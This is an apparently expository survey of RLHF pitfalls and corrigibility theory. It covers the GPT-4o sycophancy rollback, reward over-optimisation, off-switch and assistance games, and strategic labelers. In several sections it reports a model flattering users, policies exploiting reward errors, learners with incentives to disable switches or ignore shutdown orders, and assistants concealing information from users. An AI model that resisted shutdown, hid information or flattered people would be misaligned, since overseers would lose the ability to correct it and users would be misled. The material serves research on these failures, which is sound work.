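In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

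OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A calculation shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a mistake 0.5 lower than a correction, while user ratings score it 0.5 higher. At τ = 1/6, optimising against the primary signal alone takes a policy from 50% agreement to 5%. If user ratings make up 60% of the total, agreement scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 higher than a correction, and the same policy rises to 65% agreement.

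OpenAI tested the sycophantic model before releasing it. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so it was poorly suited to detecting a bias in them.

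In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case fits the theory, and here the people who wrote the prompts also rated the answers. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and called its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

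### When more reward means worse answers

A reward model can overvalue many features besides agreement. Reward over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the true gain with the large one. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true gain closely followed

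D(a − bD) for best-of-N selection, and
D(a − b log D) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-N reaches its largest gain, 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates. At a divergence of 25 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

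Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Over-optimisation occurred even though the labels always favoured the answer that the large model scored higher, so it doesn't require mistakes by evaluators. Biased human labels are an additional problem, which this experiment didn't measure.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in that data but not beyond it. Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If the reward model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, then on average half of any increase in the score is real, so true quality keeps rising.

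Later research found the same problem in DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that, in summarisation experiments, such methods performed best after only 30–40% of the training data and then got worse.

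How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much data the reward model has. Aouad and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s. A policy at KL divergence κ from the starting policy can gain at most s√(2κ). If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, a policy based on M comparisons can gain at most about s√(2 log M). They therefore recommend letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to log M, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles it. The limits also hold for labels with Bradley-Terry noise, but the analysis doesn't cover a bias that all evaluators share.

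### Why a KL penalty can fail completely

A KL penalty limits reward only if extremely high rewards are rare enough. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

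A policy optimised hard against biased feedback gives slightly more probability to answers with enormous rewards. This table compares a heavy-tailed case, where the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, with a light-tailed case, where it is e^(−t). Every policy in the table raises the average reward by at least 10.

| Rewards above | Share of answers moved there | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
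|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the divergence approaches zero as the rewards become more extreme. Increasing τ doesn't help, because for any fixed τ some policy gains more reward than it loses to the penalty. If the extreme rewards are errors, that policy is no better than the starting one, since nearly all its answers are the same and the few new ones only appear good.

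Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as τ approaches zero. They tested two open reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text sequences with extremely high rewards. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

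Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain over-optimisation in these models. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that errors and quality are related: the features with the most overestimated scores also make answers worse. Future reward signals could still be heavy-tailed. Capping rewards would prevent the extreme failure but could introduce another error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. A cap also would not correct a modest bias such as the 0.5 advantage for agreement.

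### Larger τ, early stopping or several judges?

A larger τ reduces the effect of every score difference, deserved or not. The table shows how often the policy gives agreeing answers, which earn an undeserved 0.5 more reward, and clearer answers, which earn a deserved 1 more. Each kind makes up half of the starting answers.

| τ | Agreeing answers | Clearer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 62% |
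| 1 | 62% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| 1/6 | 95% | 99.8% |

Halving the penalty weight τ from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of clearer answers by 15 percentage points and the share of agreeing answers by 11. Lowering τ further to 1/6 raises the first share by another 12 points and the second by another 22. A stronger penalty therefore makes sense if the important improvements have large score gaps and the biases have small ones.

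In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, since policies at the same KL divergence had the same true score with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Early stopping needs a measure of true quality to show when the decline begins. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward) to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, this worked better than a KL penalty. But *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on training image generators, warns that early stopping can end training before the policy has improved as much as it could. Early stopping also has no safe stopping point against a bias like the one towards agreement, which affects the policy from the first step.

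Another alternative to the KL penalty is gradient regularisation, which penalises the policy when small changes to its parameters would change the reward sharply. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that inaccurate rewards often form narrow peaks, so training should favour flatter regions. Gradient regularisation worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges. However, they don't show that it avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong, and evaluators who consistently prefer agreement could create such a region.

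An ensemble averages the scores of several judges or reward models, so that an answer can't succeed by exploiting the errors of just one. If J judges have errors with variance v and each pair of judges has correlation c, the variance of the average error is

v × [1/J + (1 − 1/J) × c].

If each judge's error has variance v, averaging ten judges with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.10v. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges reduces it only to 0.55v, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.50v.

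*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects this formula to best-of-N selection. If the judges' average error has variance V and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected answer's score overstates its quality by at most √(2V log N) on average, not counting any error shared by all answers to that prompt. With 100 candidates and v = 1, this limit is 3.0 for one judge, 1.0 for ten judges with independent errors, and 2.3 for ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

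As with human evaluators, the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so developers need an outside measure of quality. But random error in that measure looks exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two measures with independent errors, such as an automatic check of the answer and a judge from outside the ensemble. The covariance between the judges' apparent errors against the two measures then estimates the real shared error.

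## When should a learner defer to an evaluator it knows to be fallible?

A KL penalty or an ensemble of judges limits how far a learner can exploit a biased score, but the learner still aims to score well. If it instead treated each rating as evidence about what the evaluator wants, it would respond differently to a correction.

Suppose a cleaning robot gains a point for each approval and loses one for each objection. If its goal is to collect points, it benefits from preventing objections, even by hiding a broken vase. If it instead wants the house to suit the owner but isn't sure what the owner likes, an objection helps it choose better. Hiding the vase would then lose it useful information without improving the house.

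Researchers call the second arrangement an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The learner and the evaluator share a reward function, but only the evaluator knows it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this removes the learner's incentive to deceive the evaluator, because the learner's success depends on the true reward and not on the feedback.

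### Act, stop or ask?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the most drastic correction, switching the learner off. The learner can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the evaluator to allow it or switch the learner off. Switching off is worth 0, whether the learner or the evaluator does it.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Acting is then worth 2p − 1 on average. An evaluator of accuracy q allows a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so deferring is worth

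pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

Deferring beats acting when the probability q that the evaluator is right is greater than the learner's probability p that its action is good. It beats stopping when q is greater than 1 − p. At p = 0.6 the evaluator must be right more than 60% of the time for deferring to be the best option, and at p = 0.95 more than 95%. If the evaluator is right 80% of the time, deferring is best when p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

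| p | Acting | Stopping | Deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | Stop |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | Defer |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.75 | Act |

Bayes' rule shows why deferring helps only if the evaluator's verdict could change the learner's decision. If the evaluator is right with probability q = 0.8, whether the action is good or bad, an objection divides the odds that the action is good by four. Odds of 1.5 to 1 (p = 0.6) fall to 0.375 to 1, so the learner should stop. Odds of 19 to 1 (p = 0.95) fall only to 4.75 to 1, so the learner should still act.

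An overconfident learner therefore stops deferring too soon. Suppose it starts with even odds and receives one approval from an evaluator with accuracy q = 0.8, along with three copies of that approval. If it treats all four as independent, it estimates p at above 0.99 when the correct value is 0.8, so it acts without asking a supervisor who is right 90% of the time.

A learner can also have too little confidence. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the learner produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

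### How accurate does the evaluator have to be?

If the evaluator never makes a mistake, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. But the advantage can be tiny. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking it outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

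Neth points out that the assistant might mishear the answer. If it hears a share ε of answers as their opposite, asking is worth 18 − 26ε in the first case and 40.5 − 41ε in the second. Asking is still the better choice up to an error rate of 31% in the first case, but only 1.2% in the second.

The evaluator may also be better at recognising good actions than bad ones, and a bad action may cost more than a good one earns. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers settle the choice: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the evaluator's accuracy in each case. Deferring beats acting when

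(1 − p) × accuracy on bad actions × loss > p × (1 − accuracy on good actions) × gain.

Deferring is better when the harm the evaluator prevents exceeds the benefit it mistakenly blocks. Suppose an action has a 95% chance of being good, and the evaluator judges both good and bad actions correctly 80% of the time. If a good action gains 1 and a bad one loses 10, the expected value is 0.45 for acting and 0.66 for deferring. An evaluator that is less reliable than the learner is therefore still worth consulting when mistakes are harmful enough.

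Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider evaluators who err mostly when little is at stake. If the learner's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, the gain from deferring is

variance of the belief × average slope − |mean| × probability that the evaluator overrules the learner,

where the slope measures how much likelier the evaluator is to allow an action as its value rises. Suppose the evaluator perceives the value with a random error of standard deviation 1 and allows anything that seems positive. If the learner's belief has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, deferring loses 0.02. If the standard deviation is 2, deferring gains 0.32. At the other extreme, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would say almost nothing about the car's driving.

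### The value of one more question

In the game with values of +1 and −1, the gain from asking is

q − max(p, 1 − p)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.8 a question is worth 0.2, so the learner should ask if the question costs less than that.

The formula also gives the value of asking a second, equally accurate evaluator, once the learner has updated p. If the first evaluator objects, p falls to 0.27 and a second opinion is worth 0.07. If the first evaluator approves, p rises to 0.86 and a second opinion alone is worth nothing, since one objection wouldn't change the decision. Two objections would change it, so a plan to ask a second evaluator, and a third if the second objects, is worth about 0.06 before subtracting any penalty for asking. A learner that looks only one question ahead would miss this value.

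In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug. The robot would be safe but nearly useless, so when feedback is burdensome, the best policy is sometimes to act without asking. Waiting can also be a disadvantage if others might act in the meantime. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond examine whether systems still defer when several of them interact. If each expects a rival to act without consulting anyone, they may all act, even though each would have deferred if it were the only system.

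Asking an evaluator a question isn't always worthwhile, even when the answer is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but his proof assumes a learner that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth notes that a learner designed to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic learner should expect to make some updating errors, which can make it rational to refuse free information.

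### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the evaluator knows everything relevant that the learner knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows which of two operating system versions is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

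| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75, because the user can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern and make the right choice. The assistant therefore serves even a perfectly rational user better by sometimes acting without approval.

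If either the assistant or the user knows everything the other knows, that party can make every decision without any loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues find that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waits if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the full number, the assistant does better by running one type of code without asking, so that the user can infer from a request that the code is the other type. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send longer messages can also make it defer less.

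These solutions require the user to understand what a request implies. If the user ignores those implications, giving the user more information can lower the average value, and the assistant may then have an incentive to keep the user less informed. So an assistance game doesn't remove every motive for concealment.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a penalty for each question. A warehouse robot detects a broken shelf bracket that its operator can't see. Retrieving an item from the shelf would cause the operator an average loss of 840, and asking a question carries a penalty of 100. The robot doesn't know the operator's preferences, but asking is worthwhile if the probability that the operator would suffer this loss is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The robot estimates this probability at 0.5, so asking is worthwhile.

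However, the operator thinks there is only a 30% chance of a hazard, and a safe retrieval is worth 430. The expected value of approving is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so an operator who treats the question as routine will approve. The robot predicts this and doesn't ask, so the accident happens. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the robot asks and the operator stops the retrieval.

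### Following orders or inferring preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models an evaluator who orders a specific action in each round. The learner can obey, or it can use all the orders so far to infer the evaluator's preferences and choose for itself. If the learner's model is right, the best inferring learner does at least as well on average as an obedient one. If the evaluator sometimes gives bad orders, it does strictly better, but only by disobeying some orders.

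In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the learner became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. It eventually gained more from disobeying erratic evaluators than careful ones, but it took longer to learn the erratic evaluators' preferences.

A learner whose model lacks a relevant feature can do worse than one that just obeys. Suppose someone likes the taste of ordinary coffee but orders decaf in the evening so they can sleep. A learner that models only taste will treat the evening orders as mistakes and bring ordinary coffee. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm. They make the learner more obedient than it needs to be, but it still learns the right preferences eventually.

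How a learner infers preferences also affects when it defers. A maximum-likelihood learner picks the preferences that make the evaluator's orders most probable, without a prior. Milli and colleagues prove that this learner obeys the first order whenever any learner that acts on inferred preferences would. If it assumes the wrong level of rationality for the evaluator, its estimates are only rescaled, so its choices don't change. A Bayesian learner's choices can change, because the assumed rationality determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior.

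Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to detect features missing from the learner's model. The learner obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the preferences it would infer from each order alone would lead it to choose the action ordered. If they would often lead it to choose a different action, the model is probably missing features, and the learner continues to obey. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

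The check fails if the learner can't tell two actions apart. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a learner that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It passes the check because it predicts every order perfectly, but it then always carries out the bad action, so it will never shut down if shutting down is the good one.

### Fully updated deference

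A learner benefits from deferring only while the evaluator knows something that the learner doesn't, and every verdict reduces that advantage. Once no further verdict could change the learner's plan, the learner has no reason to let anyone stop it. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of fully updated deference.

A learner can have reason to disable the switch before it has finished learning. Suppose p is 0.6 and the evaluator is right 80% of the time, but the learner could reach 90% accuracy by studying records of the evaluator's past choices. Deferring now is worth 0.4. Disabling the switch, studying the records and then deciding alone is worth 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which their game does not cover because the evaluator's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

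Future opportunities also give a learner an incentive to ignore a shutdown order. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another +1. If the learner proposes the first action and the evaluator orders a shutdown, the learner does better by staying on and proposing the second. They solve this by letting the evaluator answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. An evaluator who still orders a shutdown then indicates that no other action is worth trying.

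Defenders of assistance games reply that full updating is harmless if the learner's hypotheses include the evaluator's true values and it models the evaluator's errors correctly. Such a learner overrules an objection only when the objection is probably a mistake. The defenders see the real problem as a wrong prior or a wrong model, which threatens any method that learns values. Critics answer that an off switch is most necessary when the learning has gone wrong.

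Uncertainty doesn't make a learner defer on questions it considers settled. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only about which colour people would like. It would accept advice about the colour, but not about whether to make the paperclips. In Gleave's more everyday example, a learner is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the learner concludes that the user is too embarrassed to admit to such a plain taste.

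Carey shows how much harm a wrong reward function can do. In the example, a programming error reverses a sign in the learner's reward function 10% of the time. Independently, there is a 50% chance that one of the available actions is worth −50 instead of 2. In the 5% of cases where both happen, the faulty learner is certain that the harmful action is good, so it ignores an order to take a safe action worth 1 and then an order to shut down. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever the evaluator orders.

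If engineers program the learner to obey every shutdown order regardless of its beliefs, the evaluator can order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if the learner disobeys. This is worth 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But a faulty learner may avoid the situations in which the switch works. Compensating it for the reward it would lose by shutting down didn't reliably solve this, because even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch brought the loss back. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a learner that has no incentive to remove it.

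Freedman and Gleave are more optimistic about milder departures from the original assumptions. In their variations, a learner that ignored a shutdown order usually waited or sought more information, and was unlikely to carry out the rejected action. Carey's faulty learner does carry it out, so their optimism is justified only if the learner's values are roughly right.

Deference can also be built in as an explicit objective instead of being derived from the learner's uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the learner five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task itself. Nayebi proves that this makes the learner accept correction in the partially observable off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks with imperfectly learned objectives.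 However, the learner also obeys when the evaluator is wrong, so this design is better suited to a trained operator than to an evaluator who often makes mistakes, such as a small child.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in settings with about 20 possible goals at most. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant sees the person's actions but not the plan. They both gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

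Standard reinforcement learning produced assistants that did almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks they placed were wrong. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The simulated person combined planning with imitation of five real players.

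The researchers compared this assistant with one trained to predict human building actions ("pretraining") and one further trained to imitate an expert helper ("fine-tuning"). These are the results with the simulated person on new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
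| Fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Human players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The assistant treated corrections as evidence. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other wrong blocks itself.

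The experiment included counterparts of the stages that come before RLHF, but not full RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would have required evaluators to compare single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The simulation supplied the true goal during training, so the results show that an assistant can infer goals at this scale, but not how it would cope with biased ratings.

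One proposal for chatbots is to train them with a simulated user who has a hidden task. A second language model judges whether the chatbot completed it. A chatbot that convinced the user without completing the task would get a low score, and it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But the chatbot would still be trained to maximize the judge's score, so it could exploit any bias in the judge.

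## How do the learner and the evaluator change each other's behaviour?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that an evaluator rates an answer the same way whatever the learner did before. In practice, people often judge an action against what they have come to expect from the learner, and some misreport their views to influence what it does next. The learner's answers can also change what people want, and so how they rate later answers.

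### Praise for getting better

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50, on a scale whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to treats. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the worker's group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route. On average, workers rated the first step of that route 9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

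MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such ratings measure an action's advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the learner currently does.

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The second action has an advantage of about 5 while the learner almost always takes the first, but about −5 once the learner almost always takes the third. The third action's advantage falls from 10 towards zero as the learner adopts it. This may be why trainers give less feedback over time, although they may also get tired.

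The dog experiment only partly supports this model. A dog whose behaviour was passable and never changed should have had an advantage of about zero, but it received the lowest average rating. The workers probably compared its behaviour with the ideal route as well as with its past behaviour.

### What goes wrong when a rating is read as a reward

A running average combines ratings that people gave using different standards. In the example with three actions, the second action may keep an average near 5 from when the learner was doing badly, while the third action's average drifts down towards zero. The learner then returns to the second action, although the third is better.

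A learner that maximises the sum of its ratings can also fail by collecting points forever without reaching the goal. If a trainer gives 2 points for each step towards the goal and takes away 1 for each step back, the learner gains a point every time it steps back and forward again.

TAMER, an earlier method, estimates the rating each action would get and takes the action with the highest estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many rapid rewards for staying, which added up to a large rating. When they later gave it a single small reward for staying, it moved forward. For example, if the estimates are 6 for staying and 4 for moving, and the step size is 0.5, a rating of 1 for staying lowers its estimate to 3.5. Moving then has the higher estimate, so the robot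 moves.

Their own method, COACH, uses the rating to change the policy directly:

change in the policy's parameters = α × rating × gradient of log π(action),

where α is the step size and the gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. Any positive rating therefore strengthens the action, and a rating of zero changes nothing. If trainers rate advantage accurately, the average update points in the direction that most improves the policy, and the method converges to a local optimum.

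COACH also cancels a trainer's general harshness or generosity. Suppose a learner chooses A and B equally often, and the trainer adds 1 to every rating. The extra pushes towards A and towards B are equal, so they cancel on average. If the trainer adds 1 only to the longer answer, nothing cancels the extra push, and the learner becomes biased towards that answer.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three of them with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used training strategies that suit COACH. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can settle on a worse policy when later rewards are worth less than earlier ones, because it weights all feedback equally. The paper's variant multiplies feedback at step t by γ^t, where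 γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, feedback at step ten has 35% of its full weight. The paper proves that this variant converges whether the trainer consistently gives rewards, marks actions as right or wrong, or rates advantage.

### Comparisons depend on expectations too

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that people gave similar behaviour different scores during training and attributes this to rising expectations, though ordinary noise could produce a similar pattern. Such shifts affect comparisons less because the evaluator judges both options at the same time.

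But a comparison can still depend on what the evaluator believes about the learner. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the safe road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth 1 if the car stays on it and −1 if it doesn't. An evaluator who assumes the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car stays on the road only 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2 on average, less than the safe road.

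In a human study, changing people's beliefs about the learner's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Simulations also showed that evaluators often do better when they don't assume the learner is perfect. Developers could therefore tell evaluators what the trained system will realistically be able to do, since no change to the update rule can supply that information afterwards.

### Is the evaluator teaching?

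A trainer may choose feedback for its effect on the learner, such as praising a clumsy step because it is progress. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether a learner should assume that people teach this way. They call a human literal if they only pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they act to inform a learner that assumes they are literal. A pedagogic learner assumes that the human is pedagogic.

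Suppose a robot watches someone walk along the pavement and wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is only walking home uses the grass half the time, but a teacher always uses it to show that it's allowed. A literal learner assumes the person is only walking home, so if it starts with even odds, it concludes that the odds are 2 to 1 against the grass being allowed. A pedagogic learner assumes the person is teaching, so it becomes certain that the grass isn't allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the person was only walking home.

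Milli and Dragan prove that the payoffs have this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic human, pedagogic learner
2. pedagogic human, literal learner
3. literal human, literal learner
4. literal human, pedagogic learner

The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pedagogic learner responds optimally to a pedagogic human. The second does at least as well as the third because teaching, by definition, helps a literal learner at least as much as literal behaviour does. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal learner responds optimally to a literal human. Wrongly assuming a teacher (pair 4) therefore never gives a better result than wrongly assuming a literal human (pair 2). This ranking doesn't show which mistake loses more compared with the correct assumption, because a pedagogic human is more helpful to begin with.

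The proof covers any setting where human and learner share a payoff, including ratings, but the experiment used demonstrations. Sixty people moved through a grid where they lost points on tiles of certain colours, and in half of the conditions they were told that a learner would study their route. The pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal learner did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal learner did at least as well as the pedagogic one.

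One reason is that only 70% of the would-be teachers fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pedagogic learner's accuracy to 90%, still higher than the literal learner's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the learner a model that predicted behaviour better didn't help. The literal assumption is therefore safer unless there is good evidence about how people teach.

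### When exaggeration pays

Some evaluators want to steer the learner towards their own preferences. Suppose three people report how formal a chatbot should be, and the learner averages their reports. Their honest answers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.43. If the first person reports −0.5 instead, the average falls to exactly 0.2, their preferred level. Reporting −1 would lower it too far, to 0.03.

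The median is 0.5 in all three cases. The first person can change it only by reporting more than 0.5, which moves it further from 0.2. When the result is the median of reports on a single scale, and people want it as close as possible to their own ideal, nobody gains by misreporting.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators can also have reason to misreport comparisons when a model implicitly ranks answers by Borda score, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, B has the highest Borda score, at 0.695, and A has 0.51. Suppose 40% of evaluators favour A and prefer B to C, but claim to prefer C to B. B's win rate against C then falls from 90% to 50%, which lowers its Borda score to 0.495 and puts A first.

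Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences when a learner adds up everyone's reports. Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about humour. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on humour. If both report honestly, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the learner chooses A. If the first labeler claims to dislike humour as much as they like detail, the two reports on humour cancel. A then totals 0.5 and B totals 0.75, so the learner chooses B. The first labeler's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

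### What truthfulness costs

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes must always follow one particular voter. Rules that involve chance can also mix rules of this kind with rules that choose between two fixed options.

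Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. Choosing any one labeler's favourite gives a total value of about 1, whereas the compromise gives 9.9.

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

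1. It fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each labeler's comparisons, with a weight for every feature.
2. It calculates a range of plausible weights for each labeler.
3. It takes the median across labelers for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over those medians.

If the weights are known exactly, the best policy uses as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating, and reporting the opposite sign can only hurt them. This result relies on the strong assumption that features are independent, which fails if answers can't become more detailed without becoming longer.

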